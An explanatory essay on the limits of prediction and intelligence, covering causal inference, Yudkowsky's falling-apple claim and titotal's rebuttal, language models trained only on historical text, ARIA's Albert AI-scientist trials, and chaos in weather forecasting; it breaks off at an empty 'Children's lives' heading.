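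Efficiency also depends on how finely someone describes a system. *What Is a Macrostate?* gives the example of a cubic centimetre of argon gas. Its total energy fluctuates slightly, and specifying the current value takes 33.3 bits. Of these, 28.9 bits help to predict the energy in the next millisecond and after, an efficiency of 0.87. Specifying the state of every atom takes about 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, and only half of these help to predict the atoms' states a nanosecond ahead. For someone who wants to know about the energy, tracking every atom would not be worth the effort.

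A commenter on Gietelink Oldenziel's post correctly replied that intelligence does very well on the coin problem, because a predictor can answer "50/50" and be nearly optimal. Someone who always says 50% scores exactly 1 bit, and a perfect forecaster averages 0.993 bits. An examiner would need roughly 1,600 rounds before the perfect forecaster's expected lead was twice its typical random variation. The problem is a poor test of intelligence because a genius and a novice get almost the same score. That doesn't mean the genius is unintelligent, and as the commenter also pointed out, she could use her intelligence on something else.

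Information can be valuable even when it allows only slightly better predictions. John Kelly proved in 1956 that a gambler's side information can increase the long-run growth rate of her money by exactly the mutual information, if she stakes the right fraction of it on each bet. At even odds, 0.0072 bits a round would double her money about every 140 rounds. Gietelink Oldenziel suggests that archaeology and long-range political forecasting have low predictive efficiency, but he doesn't measure it for either. Even if he is right, a small advantage in forecasting elections might be worth a great deal to someone.

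### Watching and intervening

The gardener's barometer is a good guide to rain as long as she leaves it alone. If she pushes the needle down herself, the chance of rain stays at 50%, no matter how many years of readings she has. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the probability of rain when the needle is observed to be low as P(rain | needle low), and the probability when someone has forced it low as P(rain | do(needle low)). *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) describes his framework as distinguishing seeing, doing and imagining.

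The gardener can tell the two probabilities apart because she knows how barometers work. In *The Causal Description Gap*, Emadi (2026) constructs cases in which observations alone are not enough to tell them apart. In the simplest case, two variables always match. For example, someone watching two lamps in the house opposite might see both on during half of all evenings and both off during the other half. The left lamp might power the right one, or the right might power the left.

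| What the watcher wants to know | Left lamp powers right | Right lamp powers left |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that both are on | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that both are off | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that right is off, if she sees that left is off | 100% | 100% |
| Chance that right is off, if somebody switches left off | 100% | 50% |

The first three rows are the same for both wirings, so even after a thousand years of watching, her records would contain no information about which is correct. By the data processing inequality, no algorithm could extract any. But she could find out by switching off the left lamp on a few evenings. If the right lamp ever stays on, it must be powering the left.

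The missing information grows quickly with the number of parts. If ten lamps always match, and one of them passes power to the others directly or through a chain, there are a billion possible wirings. Identifying the right one takes about 30 bits, and watching the lamps provides none of them. Emadi also describes networks in which the number of missing bits grows with the square of the number of parts. In a network with 21 parts, each of a hundred possible connections is as likely to be present as absent. Someone who only watched this network would have at most a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of correctly predicting the results of all the interventions on single parts, however much data she collected. Ten well-chosen experiments, each repeated often enough to give exact probabilities, would reveal every connection.

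Emadi designed these networks to be as misleading as possible, but the basic difficulty is general. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that for almost all causal models, some questions about interventions can't be answered from observations alone, as *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) explains. Many individual questions can still be answered by combining observations with assumptions about causes. For example, an electrician with a wiring diagram could predict what each switch would do without touching it.

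Raye concludes in *Universal Limits on Intelligence* that a superintelligence sealed in a room with all the data humanity has ever collected would still face a limit, which it could exceed only by leaving the room to intervene. He is right that there would be a limit, but it might be higher than he suggests, because humanity's data include the results of many experiments. In a randomised trial, for example, doctors choose at random who gets a drug, so the records show what happens when somebody intervenes. *3 layer causal hierarchy* notes that such trials let researchers estimate the probabilities Pearl writes with "do". The superintelligence would lack only the results that nobody had obtained and that it could not infer from the ones it had.

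Some questions remain open even after every possible experiment. Suppose that in a large trial, half the patients who take a drug recover and half die, and the same happens among patients who don't take it. The drug may do nothing, or it may save everyone who would have died without it and kill everyone who would have recovered. Both possibilities produce the same results, so the trial can't show whether a particular patient who took the drug and recovered would have died without it. Bareinboim and colleagues classify questions like this as imagining. They are a problem for the definition of intelligence as prediction, because nobody can ever observe the answer, which is needed to calculate a forecast's log score.

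### Assumptions as earlier inputs

A newly hatched tick has had no chance to learn that butyric acid comes from mammals. It responds to the acid because of an inherited connection in its nervous system. Over many generations, ticks that reacted to the right chemicals left more offspring, so the connection reflects the experience of the tick's ancestors. A language model also relies on information from outside its current input. It can correctly name the capital of France when the prompt doesn't contain the answer, because its training data did.

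The data processing inequality covers such cases if stored knowledge counts as part of the inputs. The theorem requires that an algorithm be connected to the target only through X. When evolution or training has shaped the algorithm to suit the world, X must include whatever shaped it. The limit on what a tick can predict then depends on both what it smells now and its species' past.

This reply risks making the claim about inputs nearly a tautology. If every successful prediction counts as proof that the predictor must have had some earlier input, nothing could ever refute the claim. To make a testable claim about a particular system, someone has to list its inputs before finding out how well it predicts. That is possible for a computer program with a known training set, but much harder for a person, whose inputs include a lifetime of experience and a long evolutionary history.

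A predictor can also succeed by luck. The first tick to drop at the smell of butyric acid may have done so because of a random mutation. It predicted mammals well, although neither it nor its ancestors had any evidence that the smell meant a meal. This is consistent with the theorem because mutual information is an average over all the cases that could have occurred, and most random mutations would have made the tick drop at the wrong time. Natural selection supplied the information by keeping the lucky ticks and eliminating the others.

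Predicting unseen cases requires some assumptions, as the no-free-lunch theorems imply. Suppose a forager has found that red, brown and white mushrooms are safe and now comes across a yellow one. Each of the four kinds could be safe or poisonous, which gives 16 combinations. If all 16 are equally likely, she can infer nothing about the yellow kind from the other three.

David Wolpert proved in 1996 that every learning algorithm makes the same proportion of mistakes on cases it has not seen, when averaged over all possible worlds with equal weight. Under the same average, if forecasts are graded with the log score, the best forecast is always 50%, at least for yes-or-no questions. Anyone who moves away from 50% because they think they see a pattern will score worse on average than someone who stays there.

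The theorem shows that no algorithm is better than any other in a world without regularities, though it is sometimes quoted without that condition. In the actual world, mushrooms that look alike tend to have similar effects, so an algorithm that assumes this will do better than one that doesn't. Solomonoff's method makes a similar assumption, that simple patterns are more likely than complicated ones.

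A forager who relies on such an assumption can't prove that it's true. Raye, following David Hume, explains that logic alone can't show that unobserved things resemble observed ones, since there is no contradiction in supposing that tomorrow will be different. Arguing that the assumption has worked so far would be circular. But a mind can predict well without justifying anything, as the tick does, because whether an assumption improves predictions depends on whether it fits the world.

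### Instruments

Unlike the tick, people can add to their senses. Uexküll called telescopes, microphones and radios "perception tools", to distinguish them from tools for changing things. Each turns something people can't perceive into something they can. An infrared camera, for instance, shows the body heat that a tick detects with its front legs. Such tools let an agent bring new questions into its domain, although at any moment it can still predict only what its present and stored inputs allow.

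A record of the past can sometimes replace a measurement. *What Is a Macrostate?* gives the example of a piece of iron in a magnetic field. Its response depends on how strongly it is already magnetised, so two pieces in the same field can respond differently. Someone who can't measure the magnetisation can predict the response equally well from a record of all the fields the iron has been in. Different measurements can also sometimes provide the same missing information. If the pressure and volume of a gas are known, either measuring its temperature or counting its molecules would complete the description.

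For any system whose future depends on its past in this way, knowing some additional quantity would make its history unnecessary for predicting it. But *What Is a Macrostate?* warns that there is no guarantee this quantity can be measured easily, or at all. Some measurements also lose their value quickly. If someone measures the pressure and internal energy of a litre of gas, then measures them again a year later, collisions between the molecules will have erased any connection between the two sets of readings. In chaotic systems such as the weather, small measurement errors grow so fast that even a much better instrument extends the forecast only a little.

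An agent that wants to widen its domain therefore has to choose its instruments and experiments well, and good predictions help it do so. A physicist who can work out where two theories disagree will know what to measure, while a less able colleague with the same laboratory might spend years collecting readings on which the theories agree. The first physicist will then have better inputs, even though both started with the same ones. It is also easy to underestimate how much existing inputs reveal. Yudkowsky has argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn a good deal about gravity from a few frames of film showing a falling apple.

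## How much can be inferred from very little data

Yudkowsky's argument about the apple comes from *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story with a commentary. In the story the average human IQ is 140, and one night the stars start to flicker. Each second, one star brightens or dims, giving one bit. After a month and a half Earth has received about 4.2 million bits, or half a megabyte, which form a picture. A second picture arrives ten years later, and a third ten years after that. By then physicists have inferred how many dimensions the senders' world has and a good deal about how things move in it. They test their theories by showing gifted students only the first 32 of a picture's 256 rows and checking how well the students' models predict the other 224.

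Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near making efficient use of what he saw. He claims that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, and might do so from the first frame if it showed a bent blade of grass.

The story isn't evidence for this, since Yudkowsky invented both the message and the people who decoded it. He accepts that finite data set a limit, and he describes the limit correctly. One new bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, repetition adds nothing, and a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. He objects that people hear "limited" and imagine a limit close to what humans already manage. He compares this to expecting a flame-retardant suit to protect someone from a supernova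 because the supernova's power is limited.

### Considering a theory and believing it

Yudkowsky writes that general relativity would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis", but that the superintelligence would be directly considering it. This could mean very little, because Solomonoff's ideal forecaster gives some weight to every computable theory, so it considers general relativity, along with countless wrong theories, before it sees any frames. The claim means more for a mind with limited compute, which can examine only some theories closely and has to think of them first.

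A computational physicist who writes as titotal takes the passage to make a bolder claim, that the frames make the theory probable. On this reading, three frames would put Newton's law of gravity near the top of the list of hypotheses, and one frame each of an apple and some grass would make general relativity fairly likely. Titotal admits that other interpretations are possible, but argues that a monkey at a typewriter could write down the equations without deducing them. The important question is whether the mind could use what it learned from the frames.

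Bayes's rule shows how far apart these readings are. To compare two theories after an observation, one multiplies their earlier odds by the ratio of the observation's probabilities under each theory. Near the Earth's surface, the predictions of Newton's and Einstein's theories for an apple's motion differ by less than one part in a billion. Over a fall of one metre that is less than a nanometre, while a single webcam pixel might cover a millimetre. The frames are therefore practically as probable under one theory as under the other, and the odds hardly change. If the superintelligence began by thinking Newton's theory a thousand times likelier, it will still think so after three frames, or even three thousand. The frames can favour both theories over one in which apples float, but only prior assumptions can decide between the two.

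### What a webcam can show about gravity

Titotal agrees that the first few frames would teach a superintelligence a great deal. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the patches near its centre shift further than those near its edge. Some patches disappear round one side while others appear on the other. From this the superintelligence could infer that it is seeing a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame could show that the apple's speed is changing.

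After that, each frame adds less. Three heights give an estimate of the acceleration but can't show that it is constant, because a curve of constant acceleration can pass through any three points. The fourth frame provides the first test of whether it is constant, and later frames mostly refine the estimate. If one bit of precision halves the margin of error, and each frame gave an independent, equally accurate measurement of the acceleration, the 21st would add about 0.035 bits and the 2,001st about 0.0004. Titotal gives the example of a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on, which reveals little more than a Game Boy camera would.

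The frames don't point towards Newton's law either. In his theory all masses attract one another, yet two apples falling side by side don't visibly move together. Titotal calculates the attraction between two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart. The force is

F = Gm²/r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1)/0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons,

where G is the gravitational constant. Several of the post's other figures are wrong.

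| Quantity | Titotal's figure | Direct calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Force on each apple (newtons) | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² |
| Acceleration (m/s²) | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Distance each apple moves in 10 seconds (nanometres) | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Time until they collide, with no other forces (days) | 5 | 1.2 |

The post seems not to have divided the force by the apple's mass, which makes the acceleration about ten times too small and the last two figures wrong as well. The conclusion still holds, because 1.3 nanometres is only about a millionth of a pixel. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, some seven billion times the attraction between the apples. Averaging over many films might not help, because two apples close together alter the airflow around them, which could make them drift together every time.

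Henry Cavendish did measure such an attraction in 1798, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kg, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. He could also arrange the masses as the experiment required, which a mind that only watches through a webcam cannot do.

It would see everything accelerating downwards at the same rate, and titotal lists several possible reasons. The ground might exert a constant force on all objects, or some unseen property, similar to electric charge, might pull them down. Objects might naturally speed up, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. All of these seem simpler than Newton's explanation, which requires an invisible body about 10²⁵ times as heavy as anything in the picture, with its centre millions of metres away. Even a mind that guessed this couldn't work out how the body's pull changes with distance, because under Newton's inverse-square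 law the acceleration increases by only three parts in ten million over a fall of one metre. The blade of grass doesn't help either, because the way it bends depends on its weight and stiffness, and a picture shows neither.

Finding evidence for Einstein over Newton takes even better instruments. The point at which Mercury passes closest to the Sun shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Titotal puts the excess at 38 arcseconds a century, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier's estimate in 1859. The accepted figure is about 43, and both are only about a hundredth of a degree. Another classic test, measuring the 1.75 arcseconds by which starlight bends as it grazes the Sun, required photographs of a solar eclipse.

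Titotal reveals at the end of the post that its pictures of an apple and a field of grass were computer graphics, made with programs that included neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. Titotal says this proves that nobody could derive general relativity from them. That goes a little too far, because the artists were imitating real apples and grass, so the pictures may carry some trace of the physics behind the originals. But a mind that had only the frames would have to take seriously the possibility that they showed a simulated world, and a programmer who wants an apple to fall has no reason to include curved space.

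### A kilobyte of theory, a megabyte of image

Defenders of Yudkowsky's claim point out that the basic equations of physics might fit into less than a kilobyte, while a few images hold megabytes. They think this should be more than enough data to pick out the right theory.

Most of those megabytes are repetition, since neighbouring pixels on a red apple are nearly the same red. Much of the rest, such as speckles on the skin and noise from the camera's sensor, is irrelevant to gravity. Recording the apple's height to the nearest pixel takes about 10 bits in an image 1,000 pixels high. Three frames therefore give about 30 bits on its fall, and roughly two thirds of those are needed to determine where it started and how fast it was already moving.

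Comparing sizes also leaves out simpler theories that fit the same data. Suppose a program for the rule "things speed up downwards at a steady rate" takes 200 bits and one for general relativity takes 1,000. Solomonoff's method then gives the simple rule 2⁸⁰⁰ times as much weight at the start. To reach equal weight, general relativity would need a total log score 800 bits lower on the frames, but it predicts the same pixels as the simple rule and so gets the same score. It would also need a description of the camera, the apple and the Earth before it could predict any pixels.

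These program lengths are invented, and people disagree about the real ones. Einstein's central equation has only a few symbols, but each stands for a long calculation about curved space. Newton's law needs no such calculations. On a reference machine with built-in instructions for curvature, Einstein's theory might be shorter, and three frames are too few to outweigh the choice of machine.

A better version of the defence concerns the whole image. A universe with the right laws can produce planets, chemistry, apple trees and webcams. A program that simulated such a universe and located one webcam in it might describe a film in fewer bits than a program that listed each colour and texture separately. Nobody has calculated whether it would do so for three frames. Finding that program would also require searching through possible universes, and Yudkowsky's illustration assumes infinite computing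 power. He would also bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will ever come remotely close to using its data efficiently. The theoretical limit is therefore a poor guide to what any actual mind could do with three frames.

One of titotal's rival explanations, that the apples are in an accelerating spaceship, makes the modest reading of Yudkowsky's claim more plausible. In 1907 Einstein realised that someone in a closed room can't tell whether things fall because a planet is pulling them or because the room is accelerating upwards, which physicists call the equivalence principle. Newton's theory treats it as a coincidence that heavy and light things fall at the same rate, but Einstein's requires it. A mind that saw two apples of different sizes fall together and thought of the spaceship would have had the idea from which general relativity grew.

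But Einstein also built on special relativity, his 1905 theory, in which light has the same speed for all observers moving at constant velocity. Nothing in the film suggests this, because light crosses a metre in about a ten-millionth of the time between two webcam frames.

### What Einstein had to work with

Einstein needed hardly any new observations to develop general relativity. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, notes in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that astronomers knew of only one failure of Newton's theory, the shift in Mercury's orbit, and many blamed it on an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. Einstein was troubled by a conflict between theories, because Newton's gravity acted at a distance, whereas electric and magnetic forces worked through fields. Zahavy argues that a system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. If it had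 detected the shift in Mercury's orbit, it might have added Vulcan rather than bend space and time.

Einstein had few anomalies to explain, but he had a lot of data, including the laws of electromagnetism, centuries of astronomy and careful experiments on the speed of light. Loránd Eötvös had confirmed that different materials fall at the same rate to about one part in a billion, while a webcam might manage one in a hundred. People obtained each of these results by building instruments and isolating variables, which titotal says is necessary.

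Einstein's mistakes are better evidence about algorithms. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations but rejected them, because they wrongly believed the equations would not reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak. Einstein spent two years on a worse theory before he found the error. He needed no new measurement to correct it, so his inputs had been sufficient in 1913 and he had lacked only the right reasoning.

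Zahavy concludes that large language models are structurally incapable of the "jump" to new axioms, though he thinks a model that started with Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity. He recommends giving AI systems physically realistic simulations for testing ideas, as Einstein did in thought experiments. His history shows that reducing prediction error on existing data would have been a weak guide to the new theory, but it can't establish what a language model is unable to do. Zhang (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese summary of a *Nature* report, describes how an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős in May 2026. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called this a real conceptual advance because the system introduced some small abstractions of its own, but added that it also drew on ideas already in the mathematical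 literature.

Mullainathan and his colleagues had given another AI model the orbits in many simulated solar systems, all obeying Newton's laws. According to Zhang, the model learned something, but it arrived at a different wrong law of gravity for each solar system. It had plenty of relevant data, so the fault lay in how it learned. Mullainathan suggests judging such models by the simplicity and range of their theories as well as by predictive accuracy. A prediction test can also reward range if it includes unfamiliar solar systems, where a law that fits only one solar system should do badly.

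### Models that stop before relativity

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a language model only on text written up to 1911, then testing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This requires training a new model from scratch, because telling a current one to ignore everything after 1911 does not reliably work. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that later knowledge is especially likely to affect a model's answer when it is only causally connected to the question.

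A more detailed proposal, the Einstein Test, followed in May 2026. A committee would choose a past breakthrough and give the AI system everything known before it. The system could then request experiments, and a team acting as research assistants would supply any results that scientists of the period had or could have obtained. To pass, the system must reach a solution formally equivalent to the historical one, or better. This is a fairer comparison with a working scientist than Hassabis's version, since it tests the choice of experiments as well as the use of old data. But the organisers would have to describe the unsolved problem without hinting at which facts turned out to matter.

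Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has come closest to running such a test. He trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and prompted it with several observations that the physics of the time could not explain. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Einstein explained this by proposing that light comes in separate packets of energy. Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, which effectively supplies the equivalence principle. Zhang reports that the model mostly failed, though it once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the right idea. Its answers usually imitated the style of old physics texts without showing an understanding of how the phenomena were related.

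These are small models. Hla first trained one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, on 22 billion tokens of text. He then trained it on physics books and rewarded it for reasoning about experiments that contradict nineteenth-century theory. It scored 0.58 on his physics test, and he lists a later version as his best. A related model, *GPT-1905*, has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on about 40 billion tokens.

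The largest model of this kind with published results is Talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. Hassabis's test wouldn't work on Talkie, because general relativity was already 15 years old in 1930, but researchers could test it on later inventions such as the photocopier. Levine and colleagues have so far reported simpler tests, in which they measured Talkie's log score per byte of text on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The score got worse for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

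They also tested whether such models could learn to program, although digital computers did not exist in 1930. Each model got a few examples of Python code and 100 attempts at each problem. The correct answers were all single lines or small changes to the examples. In the best answer, Talkie took a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Models of the same design trained on web pages, which contain a lot of code, did far better. The historical models are improving slowly as they get larger.

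To separate the effect of data from the effect of size, Levine and colleagues trained a second model with the same design and compute as Talkie, but on modern web text. It did better on average, and since only the data differed, the data must explain the gap. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap in general knowledge, and scanning errors probably explain some of the rest. In separate experiments, they found that models trained on machine-scanned old books performed only 30% as well, for the same compute, as models trained on copies typed out by people. Simple cleaning of the scanned text raised this to 70%.

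The failures of Hla's model are hard to explain because it has no comparable twin trained on modern text. If a model of the same size, trained on modern physics books, also couldn't reason about light and gravity, his result would show only that small models are bad at physics. Language may matter too, since Einstein and Planck published their main work in German, whereas Hla's corpus, like Talkie's, is in English. The failures could therefore come from the data, the model's size or its method, and they don't establish that the writings of 1900 held too little information. Einstein's success shows that the evidence available by 1915 was enough for at least one mind, although he also had experience of the world beyond books.

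A success would be hard to interpret as well, because later knowledge leaks into the training data. Some documents are misdated, and publishers add modern introductions to old books. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Its makers also used current Claude models to rate its answers and to hold practice conversations with it, which may have taught it modern facts as well as how to converse. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. The historical models it covers are worse at predicting events after their cutoffs, as they should be. But this general pattern can't rule out a few stray pages about relativity, which might be enough to explain a success.

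### Discovering invented laws

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) avoided the problem by inventing new laws of nature. Its *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) introduces Albert, a system that Ant Rowstron and Aayush Chadha built from several copies of a language model, each with its own job. One copy makes initial observations, another proposes hypotheses and experiments, a third chooses which to test and when to stop, and a fourth operates the instruments. A fifth condenses the notes when they grow too long.

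The researchers placed Albert in five simulated worlds, each with about five hidden rules unlike those on Earth and three to six instruments. Albert could experiment for up to 24 hours before submitting its theory. Each language model had three attempts at each world, and only the best counted. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) gives these results for two of the newest models tested.

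| Invented world | Rules GPT-5.5 found | Rules Gemini 3.5 Flash found |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | All but one | All |
| Chemistry | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ecology, genetics and physics | At most 3 of 5 in each | At most 3 of 5 in each |

No training text could have contained these rules, so the models must have worked them out from their own experiments. This counts against the view that language models can only recombine what they have read, although whoever invented the rules may have drawn on familiar patterns. The scoring was generous, because ARIA kept the best of three attempts and did not deduct points for wrong rules. But scores had risen sharply in the six months before the June 2026 trials, so the gaps in the table are weak evidence of a lasting limit.

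There were some rules in ecology, genetics and physics that no model found. ARIA describes the worlds as completely observable, which suggests that the instruments could have supplied the missing information if Albert had used them well. In chemistry, GPT-5.5 found all five rules with the same instruments and instructions that Gemini had. Both models could get the same inputs, so unless the difference in their results was luck, it came from which experiments they chose and how they reasoned about the results. That could reflect better algorithms or more compute in the models themselves, and ARIA did not test which.

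Changes to the rest of the system made less difference. In another simulated world, Albert had to mix 40 compounds into the best possible material while paying for each experiment. Over 50 attempts per model and set-up, allowing it to write its own programs or remember good strategies from earlier attempts helped surprisingly little. In some early trials, the models learned the rules more easily by looking through the records of previous attempts. ARIA had to block access to these records, because a model that reads the answer in an old log has better inputs but isn't necessarily better at discovery.

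## Limits to predicting chaotic systems and human affairs

ARIA built its invented worlds so that Albert could observe everything it needed to know. Elsewhere, three kinds of limit can make a forecast fail. A limit in the world exists when nothing present at the time of the forecast determines the outcome. A limit in present measurements exists when something does determine the outcome but nobody has measured it accurately enough. A limit in method exists when the forecaster has the right measurements but uses them badly. A better algorithm alone can remove only a limit in method.

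### How chaos limits a forecast

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially, even if its laws involve no randomness. A simple example starts with any number between 0 and 1, written in binary. At each step, double the number and drop any digit before the point. Doubling moves every digit one place to the left, so 0.1011… becomes 0.011…, then 0.11…. If someone measures only the first 20 digits, then after 20 steps the number consists entirely of digits she never measured, and she can't predict it. To forecast 20 steps further, she would need an instrument about a million times as precise. A better algorithm would not help, because she already knows the rule perfectly.

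Weather forecasters have a similar problem. Suppose their estimate of today's atmosphere has an error of e, and errors double every d days. After t days the error is e × 2^(t/d). The forecast becomes useless when its error reaches L, the typical difference between two days picked at random from the same season. Solving e × 2^(T/d) = L gives the forecast horizon:

T = d × log₂(L/e).

If errors double every d days, making measurements k times as accurate divides the starting error by k and extends the forecast horizon by d × log₂ k days. For example, if errors double every 1.5 days and start at a thousandth of L, the largest acceptable error, the horizon is about 15 days. Making the measurements 10,000 times as accurate adds only about 20 days (1.5 × 13.3).

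The figure of 1.5 days is an assumption, and estimates vary. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, whose early computer model doubled its errors every five days. In two recent models, small errors double about once a day. Measurements 10,000 times better would therefore extend the forecast limit by 13 to 66 days, depending on the doubling time.

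The formula also assumes that errors of all sizes grow at the same rate. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that errors in small features of the atmosphere grow faster than errors in large ones. Each doubling of accuracy would then extend the forecast by less than the one before. If the first added 4 days, the next 2, the next 1 and so on, the total gain could not exceed 8 days, however good the instruments became. Critics pointed out that Lorenz's model left out important atmospheric processes, and he later accepted this. But models that include those processes still put the limit of forecasting at about 15 to 17 days outside the tropics and a little over 20 days in the tropics.

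### From chaos to limits on intelligence

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) respond to Laplace with an argument based on chaos. They imagine a mind with unlimited cognitive ability and compute that still has to obey the laws of physics. Such a mind exceeds what Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires, so any limit on it would also apply to weaker minds. It could not play tic-tac-toe much better than people do, because people already play almost perfectly. Heninger and Johnson argue that it would also have little advantage in long-range forecasts of chaotic systems, because neither it nor people can make them well.

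Laplace's intellect needed exact data, which Heninger and Johnson argue no instrument can supply. Quantum mechanics limits how precisely anyone can know the state of an atom, and chaos can amplify that uncertainty until it is visible. If errors double every 1.5 days, an error the width of an atom in the position of a parcel of air would grow to 1,000 kilometres in about 80 days, or sooner if small errors grow faster. Better instruments could not extend the forecast beyond that point, because the limit would be physical.

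Heninger and Johnson add that beyond about ten days, weather simulations do worse than guesses based on the historical climate. But a good forecaster can move her probabilities from the simulation towards the long-run averages as her forecasts near that limit, and she should then do no worse than those guesses.

Averages are often predictable even when individual events are not. Nobody can predict where the number in the doubling example will be after a thousand steps, but for almost every starting value it is below 0.5 half the time. Forecasters can be confident that London will be warmer next July than next January without knowing the weather on any day of either month. Heninger and Johnson accept this for simple chaotic systems, and they think a superintelligence might find averages and patterns that people have missed. They add that in some systems the averages also change unpredictably,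 or depend on how the system started.

A second argument for a limit on intelligence is that every model leaves things out. No forecaster can represent every molecule of air or every voter, and the resulting errors build up alongside the errors in measurement. Reducing these errors can require exponentially more computation, so a computer that is only a few times faster will hardly extend the forecast. Since good decisions depend on predictions, this might suggest that intelligence itself must level off.

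That conclusion doesn't follow when an agent can keep correcting its course. If the tilt of a broom balanced on someone's palm doubles every fifth of a second, it will grow from a twentieth of a degree to more than 50 degrees in about two seconds. Nobody could keep the broom up for a minute by planning every hand movement in advance, but a person can do it by watching the broom and making small corrections, without forecasting more than a moment ahead. Sensitivity to small changes can even help. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that tiny, well-timed adjustments can hold a chaotic system in a regular pattern.

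Feedback needs frequent observations and a way to act on them. It does not help someone who must decide today whether to build a dam for the next fifty years of floods, or someone who can observe a storm but not influence it.

Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some human behaviour unpredictable too. Single neurons and small networks behave chaotically under some conditions but not others. Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that it is an open question whether chaos in the brain amplifies uncertainty all the way from atoms to decisions.

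### Weather forecasts

For decades, forecasters improved their predictions mainly by running the equations of physics in more detail on larger computers. This method can't directly use records of past weather to improve the model. *GraphCast* (2022) introduced a model that learns from those records. The model forecasts hundreds of weather variables up to ten days ahead in under a minute, and outperformed the most accurate conventional system of its kind on 90% of 1,380 measures.

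GraphCast and the older system both start from an estimate of the current weather based on largely the same kinds of observation, so the older system had not reached the limit set by those observations. GraphCast also benefits from 37 years of stored data, from 1979 to 2015, which count as inputs too. These records already existed, but forecasters now had a method that could learn from them.

Vonich and Hakim tested how much further ahead GraphCast could forecast the weather with better starting conditions. They used 732 start times, two for each day of 2020.

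1. They ran a two-day forecast from the standard estimate of the atmosphere and compared it with what actually happened.
2. They calculated how each number in the starting conditions had affected the error, and changed all of them slightly to reduce it.
3. They repeated this up to 100 times, then extended the forecast by three days and started again, until it covered two weeks.

This reduced the average squared error at ten days by 86%, and every one of the 732 forecasts improved by at least 77%. In 61 cases, with more precise arithmetic and the process extended to 32 days, a 15-day forecast was about as accurate as an ordinary 5-day one, and some skill remained after 33 days. The changes to the starting conditions were no larger than the typical errors in estimates of those conditions.

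Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting conditions required knowing the later weather. A forecaster could use the average of all 732 corrections, but adding that to the standard estimate reduced errors by only 1% to 2%.

It is also unclear whether the corrected starting conditions were closer to the truth. Each set contains millions of adjustable numbers, and in a chaotic model small changes have large effects later. The procedure may therefore have found starting conditions whose errors cancelled GraphCast's mistakes. Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving the same starting conditions to a different learned model, Pangu-Weather. Pangu-Weather benefited most at four days, when its error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Part of this gap may arise because Pangu-Weather can't use all the corrected data.

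In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) tried correcting GraphCast itself. They made small changes to its internal settings separately for each of 36 start dates in 2017, again using knowledge of the later weather.

| What they corrected | Reduction in error over ten days |
|---|---|
| Starting conditions only | 79% |
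| Model only | 76% |
| Both together | 80% |
| Model only, with a new correction for each day | 87% |

Correcting either the model or the starting conditions could have reduced the error this much by compensating for flaws in the other, so the reductions don't show which was at fault.

They made some progress by using Pangu-Weather as a check. They accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it improved both models' forecasts, and otherwise corrected GraphCast's settings instead. On a standard measure of large-scale pressure patterns, changes to the starting conditions alone reduced GraphCast's error by 31%, compared with 79% without the check. Pangu-Weather's improvement rose from 14% to 21%. With its settings corrected too, GraphCast still improved by 75%. This suggests that much of the original correction had compensated for GraphCast's own faults, though the check could still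 have missed errors that both models share.

Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that the 30-day result means the atmosphere is more predictable than people thought. The gain in Pangu-Weather is evidence that better measurements would improve forecasts, and GraphCast's advantage over conventional systems shows that better methods already have. But neither result shows how much of the remaining error comes from the atmosphere itself rather than from measurements or methods.

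### Children's lives

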